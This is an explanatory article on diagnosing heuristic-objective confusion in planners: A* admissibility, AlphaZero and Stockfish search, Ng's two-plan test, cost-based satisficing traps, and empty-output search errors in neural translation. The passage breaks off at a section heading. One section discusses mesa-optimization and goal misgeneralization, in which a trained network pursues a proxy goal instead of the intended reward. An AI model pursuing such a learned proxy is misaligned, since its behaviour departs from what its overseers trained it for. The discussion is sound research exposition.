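# Telling a planner's search heuristic from its objective: diagnosis in hand-designed planners and in neural networks

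## Objective, heuristic and value function: what a planner can confuse

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs, such as route finders and chess engines, that work out a sequence of actions before taking any of them. Every such program judges finished plans by an objective, the standard that makes one plan better than another, such as total cost or total reward. It also has to choose which unfinished plans to work on next, because there are nearly always too many to try them all. It makes this choice using a heuristic, an estimate or rule that puts some partial plans first and drops others. Sometimes a quantity meant only to guide the search determines which plan is chosen, against the objective. The planner then returns a worse plan than it could have found, though the plan may look sensible. The literature has no established term for this fault,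 which can be described as heuristic-objective confusion.

### States, actions, plans and rewards

The standard definitions come from classical planning, where the planner knows the initial state completely and each action has one certain outcome. *Is This a Good Decision?*, by Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, defines a state as a set of facts. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it), facts that it adds, facts that it deletes, and a cost of zero or more. A state passes the goal test if it contains every fact in the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that passes this test, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost, and suboptimal otherwise.

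The puzzle game Sokoban fits these definitions, and researchers have analyzed the internals of a learned planner in more detail there than in any other game. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of floor and walls, and pushes a box one square by stepping onto the box's square. If a wall or a second box blocks the push, neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The level ends when every box is on a target square. The state is the layout of the board, the actions are the moves, and the obvious cost is one per step.

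Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network trained on levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer ring is wall. The training method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The reward was:

- −0.1 for every step
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
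- +10 for solving the level

A level that starts with all four boxes off their targets therefore gives a total reward of 14 when solved, less 0.1 per step. A solution in 30 steps scores 11 and one in 40 steps scores 10. The step penalty differs between studies. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), whose training set-up Taufeeque and colleagues followed closely, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) both give −0.01 per step. With that penalty, the same solutions score 13.7 and 13.6. The shorter plan is better under either reward, but its advantage is about 9 percent of the total with the larger penalty and less than 1 percent with the smaller one. Interpreting a finding that a trained network is indifferent to plan length therefore requires knowing which penalty was used in training.

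A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, or from taking a given action in a state. If the only rewards are negative costs, the exact value of a state is minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan from there. A perfect heuristic would give the same number with the opposite sign. A heuristic and a value function can therefore differ only in sign and in how the program uses them, which is a large part of why they are easy to confuse.

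### A* search and what admissibility guarantees

A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, is the standard algorithm for finding a cheapest plan. It keeps an open list of states that it has reached but not yet expanded. To expand a state is to generate every state one action away from it. For each state n on the list A* stores g(n), the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the heuristic's estimate of the cost still to come. The sum

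f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

estimates the cost of the best complete plan through n. A* removes the state with the lowest f. If that state passes the goal test, the search stops and returns the path to it. Otherwise A* expands the state, adds the new states to the list, lowers g wherever the new path is cheaper than the old one, and goes round again.

A heuristic h is admissible if it never overestimates, meaning that h(n) ≤ h\*(n) for every state n, where h\*(n) is the true cost of the lowest-cost plan from n. With an admissible heuristic, A\* returns an optimal plan. Suppose A\* were about to stop at a goal with cost C while a plan of lower cost C\* existed. Some state on that plan would still be on the open list with its correct g. Its f would be at most C\*, because h does not overestimate, so A\* would have removed that state before the goal.

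A small example shows how an overestimate can change the plan A* returns. Two routes lead from the start to the goal. The route through A costs 1 and then 4, for a total of 5, and the route through B costs 2 and then 1, for a total of 3. With h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1, both admissible, f(A) is 4 and f(B) is 3, so A* expands B, reaches the goal at cost 3 and stops. If h(B) is raised to 4, f(B) becomes 6. A* then expands A first, puts the goal on the list with f = 5, removes it before reaching B, and returns the plan that costs 5. The action costs and the goal test are correct, so the error comes from the heuristic alone. Not every overestimate leads to a worse plan. With h(B) = 2.5, still more than double the true cost, f(B) is 4.5, so A* reaches B before it stops and returns the optimal plan. An inadmissible heuristic is therefore a reason to suspect that a plan is suboptimal, but confirming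 it requires finding a cheaper plan.

Consistency is a stricter condition. A heuristic is consistent if h(s) ≤ cost(a) + h(s′) whenever action a leads from s to s′, so the estimate never falls by more than the cost of the step. If it is also zero at every goal, it is admissible. With a consistent heuristic, A* has already found the lowest-cost path to a state by the time it removes that state from the list, so it never has to expand the state again. With a heuristic that is admissible but inconsistent, a lower-cost path may turn up later, and the program must put the state back on the list. Without this re-opening step, A* can return a suboptimal plan even though the heuristic never overestimates.

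Designers sometimes give up admissibility on purpose. Weighted A* multiplies an admissible heuristic by a factor w greater than 1. This usually makes the search faster, and the resulting plan costs at most w times the optimum. The heuristic then influences which plan the search returns, but within a limit the designer set by choosing w.

### The four parts of a search algorithm

In an appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that any search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the states each action leads to, a heuristic that determines what to expand, and a value function that determines which plan to choose when the search ends. They use "value function" broadly. In A*, for example, it is the actual cost of a finished path, not an estimate.

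Chess engines have to estimate a position's value because the true objective (win, draw or loss) usually lies too many moves ahead to search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, an open-source chess program, worked at the time. Stockfish scored a position as a weighted sum of features such as material and king safety. Minimax search then carried the scores back to the current position, assuming that each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta pruning skips any branch that provably cannot change the search's result. Newer versions of Stockfish replace the weighted sum with a learned evaluation function.

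AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues introduced, replaces the hand-written knowledge with a neural network that has two outputs for each position: a prior probability for every move, and a value v that estimates the outcome of the game. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the prior as a "first glance" at the board that gives the order in which the search considers moves. The search runs many simulated lines of play. At each position it follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where Q is the average value found so far behind move a. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the second term as

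U(s,a) = C(s) · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

P is the prior, N is the number of times the search has tried a move, the sum runs over all moves b in the position, and C grows slowly during the search. The search tries moves with a high prior early. As a move's count rises, its U shrinks, and whether the search picks it again depends mainly on Q.

| Part | A* | Alpha-beta search (Stockfish) | AlphaZero |
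|---|---|---|---|
| State representation | Set of facts | Chess position | Board position, coded as a stack of grids |
| Transition model | Preconditions and effects of actions | Rules of chess | Rules of the game |
| Heuristic (what to expand) | g + h | Move ordering and pruning rules | Q + U |
| Final choice | Path cost g | Evaluation function at the ends of lines, carried back by minimax | Number of visits to each move at the root |

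The last cell differs from the appendix, which attributes AlphaZero's final choice to the backed-up values. According to Silver and colleagues, in matches the program plays the move that the search visited most often, and those visits depend on both the values and the prior. The distinction hardly matters with many simulations, but with few, the prior has a real influence on which move is played.

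Several quantities in the table have two roles, and most of them do so legitimately. In A*, g helps to order the search and also measures the finished plan. Stockfish sorts moves by the results of a shallow search before it searches deeper, so it uses the same evaluation function to order moves and to evaluate them. AlphaZero's v guides the simulations and, through the visit counts, determines the move. Double use is harmless if the quantity is the objective or a good enough estimate of it, and if using it to guide the search cannot rule out a better plan.

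Some of Stockfish's pruning rules affect only the speed of its search, while others can also change the move it chooses. With alpha-beta pruning, poor move ordering slows the search but doesn't change the answer. Null-move pruning assumes that passing the turn would be worse than moving, which is usually true in chess but fails in zugzwang, where every available move does harm. In those positions, a rule meant to save time can remove the best move before the evaluation function scores it.

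### Three forms of the confusion

**The heuristic overrides the objective.** This happens in the A* example with h(B) = 4 and in a null-move cut in zugzwang. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) gives an even simpler example. Three actions have true values 0, 0 and 1, and the policy network gives them prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The planner has time for two simulations, so it tries the two most probable actions, finds that both are worth 0 and returns one of them. Sampling an action from the prior without searching would have earned 0.2 on average. The planner's values for the two actions it tried are correct, but it never tried the best action.

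To fix this, they sample the candidates without replacement, in proportion to the prior, so that an unlikely action can still be included. In this example, the third action would be among the two candidates about 49 percent of the time. Their rule for the final choice then adds the prior's score to a rescaled value, so the prior still explicitly affects the decision. They prove that if the values are correct, the expected result is never worse than following the prior. They also note that AlphaZero works well with many simulations, so this form of the fault occurs mostly when the simulation budget is small.

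**The objective serves as a poor search guide.** This is the reverse mistake. An objective can score finished plans correctly and still be almost useless for ranking unfinished ones. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (2019) reports a Sokoban experiment without the extra reward for each box placed, in which an agent moving at random earned a reward on fewer than 3 in a million steps. A search that ranks partial plans by the reward collected so far would find nearly all of them tied. Rewarding each box placed causes a different problem. Some levels can only be solved by temporarily pushing a box off its target to let another one past. This lowers the total reward by 1 until the box is put back, so a search guided by reward so far will delay the move. Given unlimited time, a complete search still finds the right plan. It fails when time runs out, because the order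 of expansion then determines which plans it can choose from. This form strictly meets the definition of the confusion only in that case.

**A training aid becomes a learned goal.** The +1 for each box is there partly because a learner would otherwise almost never receive a reward. A network might learn to maximize the number of boxes on targets, and quickly park three boxes in a way that blocks the fourth. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain why training may fail to prevent this. In their example, a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight behave identically, so rewarding behaviour cannot favour one over the other. They add that training may even favour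 the proxy, since a system that aims to press the button doesn't have to work out each time how pressing it leads to light. Work on goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, studies the same failure by observing behaviour.

For the third form, it matters which objective the planner is judged against. The Sokoban training reward includes the +1, so a network that values boxes on targets partly agrees with that reward and goes wrong only where it gives up the +10. The third form also responds differently to extra computing time. More search tends to fix a planner whose heuristic hides good plans, because the planner still has the correct objective and can apply it to more of those plans. If the objective itself is wrong, more search produces plans that score better on that wrong objective.

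### From written code to trained networks

In a hand-written planner, an engineer can test each part separately. The heuristic is a named function, so the engineer can call it on any state, compare its estimate with the true remaining cost on small problems, or replace it with zero and see whether the chosen plan changes. A few lines of separate code can add up the cost of the returned plan. AlphaZero is an intermediate case. One network computes both the prior and the value, and nobody can read its weights, but it produces the two outputs at known points and ordinary code combines them.

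A network that has learned to plan by itself has no such points. The DRC, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, takes in a picture of the level and outputs a move and a value estimate. Everything in between is arithmetic on unlabelled numbers. The value estimate is of limited help, because training tunes it to predict reward and the network may choose its moves some other way.

Hubinger and colleagues supplied the vocabulary for this case. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The base objective is what training selects for, and the mesa-objective is what the trained model's own search selects for. In symbols, training picks parameters

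θ\* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The first maximization runs over parameters θ, the second over policies π, which are rules that map states to actions. Training scores the policy and never the mesa-objective directly, so the two objectives can differ. The behavioural objective is a third kind, and it is whatever the system appears to maximize from the outside. Even a bottle cap has one, since it behaves as if its aim were to keep water in, although it does no search. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a system is an optimizer, because that depends on its internal structure.

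Researchers disagree about whether real networks contain a separable objective. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues themselves thought it likely that many trained models were just networks of highly tuned heuristics, and conceded that "optimizer" had no precise general definition. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go much further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internals. They criticize a behavioural measure that counts a mouse as seeking cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its moves. They point out that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. They also ask how one would tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. They argue that examining a network's internals doesn't avoid the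 problem, because a classifier trained to detect goals in its activations depends on which examples the classifier's makers took to be goal-directed.

These objections are strongest when the question is open-ended, such as whether a system has a goal and what that goal is. The question about a Sokoban network is narrower. The reward is known, and one can test whether the network ranks two particular plans as the reward does, and whether changing some internal quantity changes the ranking. The practical lesson of the missing cheese is then to test on levels where the candidate objectives disagree. The tennis problem remains, because for any finite set of levels, some finer-grained objectives would fit equally well.

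Other researchers have looked for goals inside networks anyway. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) acknowledges that no established method exists for attributing goals, and combines behavioural tests with probes, simple models trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) requires an internal goal to be in place before the action, allow for different means, and persist while the system carries it out. Taufeeque and colleagues state outright that a mesa-optimizer exists in a network that plays Sokoban, and that they have found its internal planning process and its learned value function. By their account, the quantity that ranks plans in this network does not depend on plan length, and the preference for short plans comes from how the search runs. If that is right, part of what the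 reward encourages is in the network's heuristic but missing from its objective.

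## Telling a misleading heuristic from a wrong objective in a hand-designed planner

When a planner with separately written parts returns a bad plan, an engineer can usually find out which part to examine first by comparing that plan with a reference plan that the engineer has independent reason to think is better. The engineer scores both with the planner's own objective. If the reference scores better, the objective ranks the pair correctly and the search missed the better plan. If the returned plan scores better or the two tie, the objective is wrong, and a longer search with the same objective would not favor the reference.

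Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test. His main example is a speech recognizer that outputs "I love robots" when the speaker said "I love machine learning". The recognizer scores each transcript by its estimated probability given the audio and looks for the best one with beam search, which extends transcripts word by word and keeps only a few high-scoring ones at each step. If the correct transcript scores higher than the output, the engineer should improve the search, for instance by keeping more candidates. Otherwise, the engineer should improve the scoring. Ng recommends running the test on the errors in the development set, the examples set aside for tuning a system, and counting how many come from each cause. If 95 percent come from the scoring, even a perfect search would remove only about 5 percent of the errors.

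The reference doesn't have to be optimal, only better than what the system produced. Ng also describes a learned controller that lands a helicopter with its engine off, less smoothly than a human pilot does. If the reward function gives the pilot's landing a higher reward, the learning algorithm is failing to maximize the reward. If it doesn't, the reward function is measuring the wrong thing.

The test depends on a judgement from outside the planner that the reference really is better. It also covers only the two plans compared. When the reference scores better, a third plan that is worse than both might score better still, and an improved search would then find that one. This has happened in machine translation, as described at the end of this section.

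### The test on a small graph

Suppose two routes lead from S to G. The step from S to A costs 1 and the step from A to G costs 3, so the route through A costs 4. The step from S to B costs 2 and the step from B to G costs 4, so the route through B costs 6. The heuristic gives h(A) = 7 and h(B) = 3.

A* expands S and computes f(A) = 1 + 7 = 8 and f(B) = 2 + 3 = 5. It expands B and puts G on the open list with f = 6. Since 6 is less than 8, it removes G next and returns the route of cost 6. The planner's cost function gives 4 for the route through A, so the search is at fault. With h(A) = 3, the true remaining cost, f(A) falls to 4. A* then expands A before B, reaches G at cost 4 and returns that route.

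The mistake could instead be in the objective. In this example, h(A) stays at 3, but someone has entered the cost of the step from A to G as 6. A* expands A, puts G on the list at cost 7, expands B, lowers the cost of G to 6 and returns the route through B. The output is the same as in the faulty-heuristic case above, but the test gives the opposite result because the planner's cost function now gives 7 for the route through A and 6 for the route through B.

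| Planner's cost for A to G | h(A) | Route returned | Planner's cost via A | Planner's cost via B | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 7 | Through B | 4 | 6 | Search at fault |
| 3 (correct) | 3 | Through A | 4 | 6 | No error |
| 6 (wrong) | 3 | Through B | 7 | 6 | Objective at fault |
| 6 (wrong) | 7 | Through B | 7 | 6 | Objective at fault |

In the last row both parts are wrong, but the test detects only the error in the objective. After the engineer corrects the cost to 3, the planner still returns the route through B, and a second run of the test locates the fault in the search. The test is therefore worth repeating after every repair.

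Setting the heuristic to zero everywhere provides an independent check. A* without a heuristic is Dijkstra's algorithm, which is slow but always finds the lowest-cost plan under the costs it is given. With this change, the planner in the first row switches to the route through A, but the one in the third row returns the same plan because the wrong cost is still there.

### Common search faults and how to recognize them

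To check whether a heuristic h overestimates on a small problem, an engineer can search backwards from the goal to compute the true remaining cost from every state, then look for states where h is higher. An overestimate doesn't always make the search return a worse plan. In the graph above, any h(A) below 5 still leads to the cheaper route. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer bound the extra cost for A*-like searches in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*. When the search stops, some state on an optimal path is still on the open list. The returned plan can exceed the optimal cost by at most the overestimate at that state, plus any error in the recorded cost of reaching it. In the graph above, that state is A, the overestimate is 4 and the recorded cost is correct, so the returned plan could have cost up to 8.

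**Ranking by h alone.** Greedy best-first search expands the state with the lowest h and ignores g, the cost of reaching that state. With h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1, neither of which overestimates, it goes through B and returns the route of cost 6, while A* returns the route of cost 4. Even a perfect heuristic doesn't prevent this fault. If the step from S to A cost 10, the route through A would cost 13, but a greedy search with the exact values h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 4 would still take it. To check for the fault, an engineer can raise the cost of an early step without changing the heuristic values of the states after it. If the planner keeps returning the same plan however high that cost gets, its search is ignoring g.

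**Stopping when the goal is generated.** A* should test for the goal when it removes a state from the open list. A program that tests when it generates a state can return the first route it completes. With h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1 again, f(B) is 3 and f(A) is 4, so the program expands B, generates G at cost 6 and stops. A correct A* would leave G on the list, expand A and find the route of cost 4. The mistake is visible in the open list when the program stops, because the list still holds A with f = 4, below the cost of the returned plan. A correct A* never stops with such a state on the list if its heuristic is zero at the goal, even if the heuristic overestimates elsewhere.

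**An inconsistent heuristic without re-opening.** This case needs a different graph, in which two paths meet before the goal. S leads to X directly at cost 3, or through Y at cost 1 + 1, and X leads to G at cost 3. The best plan goes through Y and costs 5. The heuristic values are h(Y) = 4, which is exact, and h(X) = 0, which is too low but admissible. A* first expands X, reached at cost 3, and puts G on the list at 6. It then expands Y and reaches X at cost 2. A program that never re-opens a state does not expand X again, so it returns the plan of cost 6. The symptom in a log is a lower-cost path to an already expanded state, followed by no new expansion of that state.

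Valenzano and colleagues show that the extra cost from this fault is at most the total inconsistency along an optimal path, which is the sum, over the steps where h falls by more than the step's cost, of the excess. In the example, h falls by 4 on a step of cost 1, so the total is 3, and the extra cost is 1. They also mention a variant in which the program updates the recorded path to X but still doesn't expand X again. In the example, that variant returns the plan of cost 5, but its recorded cost for G is still 6. An engineer who applies the two-plan test should therefore add up the step costs of the returned plan instead of using the cost recorded by the search.

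**Trusting an evaluation at a fixed depth.** A chess program that searches every line to the same depth may stop just after its queen captures a defended pawn. It counts the pawn as won because the search ends one move before the recapture, an error called the horizon effect. A program may also play pointless delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss past the end of its search. The usual symptom is a sharp change in the score, and often a different chosen move, when the search goes one or two moves deeper. Programs commonly reduce the problem by extending a line until no captures are pending.

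The result of the two-plan test here depends on what the engineer counts as the objective. If the objective is the evaluation at the fixed depth, the bad move scores better and the objective appears to be at fault. If it is the outcome of the game, the better move scores better and the search is at fault. Treating the outcome as the objective is more useful when a deeper search with the same evaluation function corrects the move. If the program still prefers the bad move at every depth it can reach, the evaluation function probably needs changing.

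### Deliberate trades of quality for speed

The test shows that a search missed a better plan, but the designer may have accepted that in advance. Weighted A* is the standard example. Suppose the admissible estimates in the first graph were 2.8 for A and 1.2 for B, and the designer multiplied them by 2.5. The products are 7 and 3, the same values that caused the error above, and the planner returns the same route of cost 6. But the weight guarantees only that the plan costs at most 2.5 times the optimum. The optimum here is 4, so any plan costing up to 10 is within the guarantee, and the planner is working as designed. A plan costing 11 would have been a fault. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Avoiding Reopenings in Best First Suboptimal Search* (Chen and Sturtevant, 2021) covers more general guarantees, in which the designer can set the limit as any function of the optimal cost,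 such as the optimum plus a constant.

Designers often leave out re-opening deliberately too, and this can save a lot of time. Valenzano and colleagues ran weighted A* on 35,360 pathfinding problems, on maps where obstacles covered 40 percent of the squares. With a weight of 10 and re-opening, the search made 3.28 times as many expansions as ordinary A*, and 91 percent of them were repeats. Without re-opening, it made 0.30 times as many as ordinary A*. Weighted A* still guarantees its bound without re-opening if the underlying heuristic is consistent. Chen and Sturtevant prove that with an inconsistent heuristic, no ordering rule of the broad kind they study can guarantee the bound without re-opening. A designer who combines weighting, an inconsistent heuristic and no re-opening therefore loses the guarantee, possibly without noticing.

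Greedy search is a reasonable choice when any plan will do, and a chess program has to stop searching each line at some point. Stopping as soon as the goal is generated is harder to defend in a planner meant to return optimal plans, although it is safe in breadth-first search when all actions have equal cost. In each case, whether a worse plan counts as a fault depends on what the designer guaranteed, if anything.

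### When the objective is a poor guide

In *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*, Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2011) studied the reverse mistake of using the objective to guide search when it is a poor guide. They looked at satisficing planning, in which the user wants a good plan soon and doesn't insist on the best one. Many such planners rank partial plans by estimated total cost because the user wants to minimize cost. They argue that this fails when some actions have much lower costs than others.

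They imagine a problem whose two best plans have 10 actions and 1,000 actions, and the longer one may have the lower cost. Let b be the number of choices at each step. A search that tries short plans first should find the 10-action plan in time proportional to b^10 at most. Proving which plan has the lower cost also requires finding the 1,000-action plan, which generally takes time on the order of b^1000. A* returns nothing until it has both found a plan and proved it optimal, so a user who would have accepted the short plan has to wait for a proof that will never finish in practice.

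The trap depends on the ratio ε of the lowest action cost to the highest. If the lowest cost is a ten-thousandth of the highest, a search ordered by cost can take up to 10,000 low-cost actions before it tries one high-cost action. In the worst case, the time to find a plan of d actions grows from b^d to b^(d/ε).

The simplest example in *The Two-Edged Nature of Diverse Action Costs* (Fan, Müller and Holte, 2017) is a counter with k bits. It starts at 0 and has to reach 2^k − 2 by adding or subtracting 1, and it wraps around at the ends. Each step costs 1, except that wrapping around costs 2^(k−1). Subtracting twice solves the problem at a cost of 2^(k−1) + 1, while counting all the way up costs 2^k − 2, nearly twice as much. The best plan is also the shortest, but its first step is the expensive one. According to the paper, Dijkstra's algorithm expands 3 states for this goal if every step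 counts as 1, and 2^(k−1) + 2 states with the real costs. For a 20-bit counter, the second number is 524,290.

The same thing happens in a travel problem where boarding or leaving a plane costs 1 and a flight costs 7,000 or 10,000. If the heuristic fails to foresee one necessary flight, the correct partial plan's f is higher by the cost of that flight. Moving a passenger pointlessly on or off a plane raises f by no more than about 2. Cushing and colleagues estimate that the search will shuffle passengers to a depth of about 5,000 moves before it tries the flight. In practice, it goes through every possible arrangement of passengers first.

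They tested this on LAMA, the planner that led the cost-sensitive satisficing track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. Their variant, LAMA-size, ranks partial plans by number of actions but still compares finished plans by cost. The scores below use the competition's measure, which compares each plan's cost with that of a good reference plan, and higher scores are better.

| Problems | LAMA | LAMA-size |
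|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous (the travel problem) | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| Elevators | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Woodworking | 76.6% | 64.1% |

Cushing and colleagues had included woodworking as a likely counterexample, because its action costs don't differ much. In the travel problem with more than about eight passengers, LAMA finished only its first, greedy stage, while LAMA-size found the same first plan and then improved it. A planner that quickly finds one plan and then stops improving it may therefore have this fault. Cushing and colleagues explain that features such as LAMA's delayed use of the heuristic hide the problem, because they push the search deep enough to find one plan before it gets stuck.

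A second planner, SapaReplan, gave similar results on problems with three cities, scoring 43.7 percent when guided by size and 33.3 percent when guided by cost. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two versions also weighted their heuristics differently. The size-guided version multiplied its heuristic by 2 and the cost-guided version by 5. The cost-guided version used the larger weight because it found no plans with a small one, as the theory predicts.

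The remedy is to use one measure to guide the search and another to judge the plans. Cushing, Benton and colleagues (2017), in *Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects of Ill-behaved Evaluation*, propose guiding the search with a substitute that rises steadily as plans get longer and still follows the true objective reasonably well. The simplest substitute is the number of actions. A better one, which LAMA-size uses, estimates the best way to finish under the true objective and then counts the actions in it. With either substitute, the planner keeps searching after it finds a plan and uses the true objective to decide which plan is best so far and which partial plans can no longer beat it.

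The same problem occurs when the objective is to finish as early as possible. Adding an action that runs alongside others often doesn't change the finishing time, so many partial plans tie. Cushing, Benton and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the planner Temporal Fast Downward solved 103 competition problems when guided by finishing time and 146 when guided by cost.

Wilt and Ruml, in *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs*, also found that searches expand more states as the ratio between the highest and lowest action cost rises. Fan and colleagues argue that varied costs can just as easily help the search. In one printer-control problem from a planning competition, where action costs ranged from 125 to 127,790, A* expanded 61,458 states with the real costs and 2,453,418 when every action was given a cost of 1.

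They also prove that for Dijkstra's algorithm the advantages cancel out. For any two states at different distances from the start, the algorithm expands the nearer one when the farther one is the goal, and never the reverse. Each such pair therefore adds exactly one expansion to the total over all possible goals, so apart from ties, the total is the same for every cost function. For a ten-bit version of the counter, the totals are 523,265 with equal costs and 523,520 with the real ones.

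The theorem covers only searches without a heuristic, and it averages over all goals. Cushing and colleagues had already given a reason in 2011 to doubt that this is the right average. In a 1,000-bit counter, most goals are out of reach of any search. Of the reachable goals, a search by size finds those on both sides of the start, while a search by cost finds only those on the low-cost side. That seems a good answer for satisficing planning, but the printer problem is still evidence against any fixed rule. The 2017 paper suggests guiding by cost when the highest action cost is at most 100 times the lowest, and by size otherwise. The ratio in the printer problem is about 1,000, so the rule would select size. Fan and colleagues measured the search for an optimal plan under each set of costs, so their result doesn't refute the rule directly. It is still safer to run the planner with both guides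 and compare the resulting plans by their real costs.

The two-plan test can't distinguish this trap from a misleading heuristic, because the reference plan scores better in both cases. In the trap, however, the heuristic need not overestimate anywhere, and the search log contains long runs of low-cost actions during which f hardly rises. Editing the action costs to speed up the search would be a mistake, because it would also change which finished plan scores best.

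### Search errors and model errors in translation

The best-known case of a search fault that hid a fault in the objective comes from machine translation. A neural translation model gives every possible translation of a sentence a probability, and a search builds the translation word by word, looking for the most probable one. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), distinguishes search errors, in which the program doesn't find the most probable translation, from model errors, in which the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. The usual method, beam search, is very simple compared with the models, so one might expect most mistakes to be search errors.

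Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, checked this by building an exact search. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation's score can only fall as it grows. The search can therefore safely drop any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one. It was too slow for everyday use but fast enough to find the model's most probable translation for each of the 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set. BLEU, the quality measure in the table, scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

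| Search | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps 1 candidate) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search (keeps 10) | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave the highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search had produced good translations because it failed to find the empty one. Keeping 100 candidates reduced search errors only to 53.6 percent, and BLEU fell because the translations became too short. A larger model prepared for a translation competition still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8 percent of sentences.

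An engineer who compared only beam-search outputs with human translations would not have discovered this, since the empty translation was never among the outputs. Whenever the two-plan test points to a search fault, it is therefore worth also scoring a few degenerate plans, such as doing nothing or stopping at once. Beam search gave the translations a sensible length even though the model's scores favoured short ones. A search can thus supply a preference that the objective lacks, as Taufeeque and colleagues report of their Sokoban network.

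Later researchers disagreed about what was wrong. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the rule of choosing the single most probable translation, not the model's probabilities. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from their models. For most sentences the empty translation never appeared, and where it did, it appeared about 1.2 times on average. The model divides its probability among so many reasonable translations that each has very little, so an empty translation can be unlikely and still be the most probable one.

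Their alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, samples several translations and picks the one most similar on average to the others. An empty translation does badly because it resembles none of the others. With 30 samples per sentence, the method beat beam search on a different quality measure for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, with an average score of 26.0 to 24.3. For German, where data were plentiful, it scored lower than beam search, 34.4 to 37.1. On this account, the model's probabilities are sound, and the mistake was to use them directly as the objective. Later work on the method includes *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025).

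The problem also varies with the task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of words, where there is usually one right answer. The empty output was almost never the most probable, and greedy search often found the output that was. In translation, the ranking errors go beyond the empty output. In an example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), an exact search for the ten highest-scoring translations ranked the empty one first and the best translation of the ten last.

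Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, explain why even a perfectly trained model can have this fault. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as that fraction is below one third. But suppose the task is to write an abstract for a scientific paper, with 2^100 equally good answers. Each good answer is so improbable that a bad output is the most probable unless the fraction is below about 8 in 10^30. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would give its highest score to a bad output but almost never produce one when sampled.

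They found the same pattern in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whose most probable response was empty for 70.7 percent of prompts. In two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 percent. When they required an exact length, the most probable outputs of a translation model were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as the length allowed a full sentence. They could test this only up to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). Stahlberg and Byrne had concluded that a length constraint could not fix the problem, but they based this on setting a minimum length, which still allowed the search to return the shortest outputs permitted. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search did slightly better than beam search, with a BLEU of 37.9 against 37.0 on the roughly half of the test set where the experiment was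 feasible.

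## Finding and proving suboptimal plans when the best plan is unknown

A tester who wants to score a planner's output against a better plan must first find one. Tools such as VAL can check that a plan reaches the goal and add up its cost, but they can't determine whether a lower-cost plan exists. That generally requires optimal planning, which is the task the suspect planner may have failed at. The organizers of the International Planning Competition have had this problem since 2004, when the competition added a track for optimal planners. They computed optimal plans in advance with solvers each written for one kind of problem, or proved lower bounds by hand (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023, *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*), but neither method helps with a new kind of problem.

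A tester can learn a lot without knowing the optimal cost. The easiest procedure is to look for contradictions between the planner's answers to related problems. If that reveals a suboptimal plan, a second procedure can find the step where the plan goes wrong. A third, the most demanding, changes the planner so that it outputs a proof that no lower-cost plan exists.

### Comparing answers to related problems

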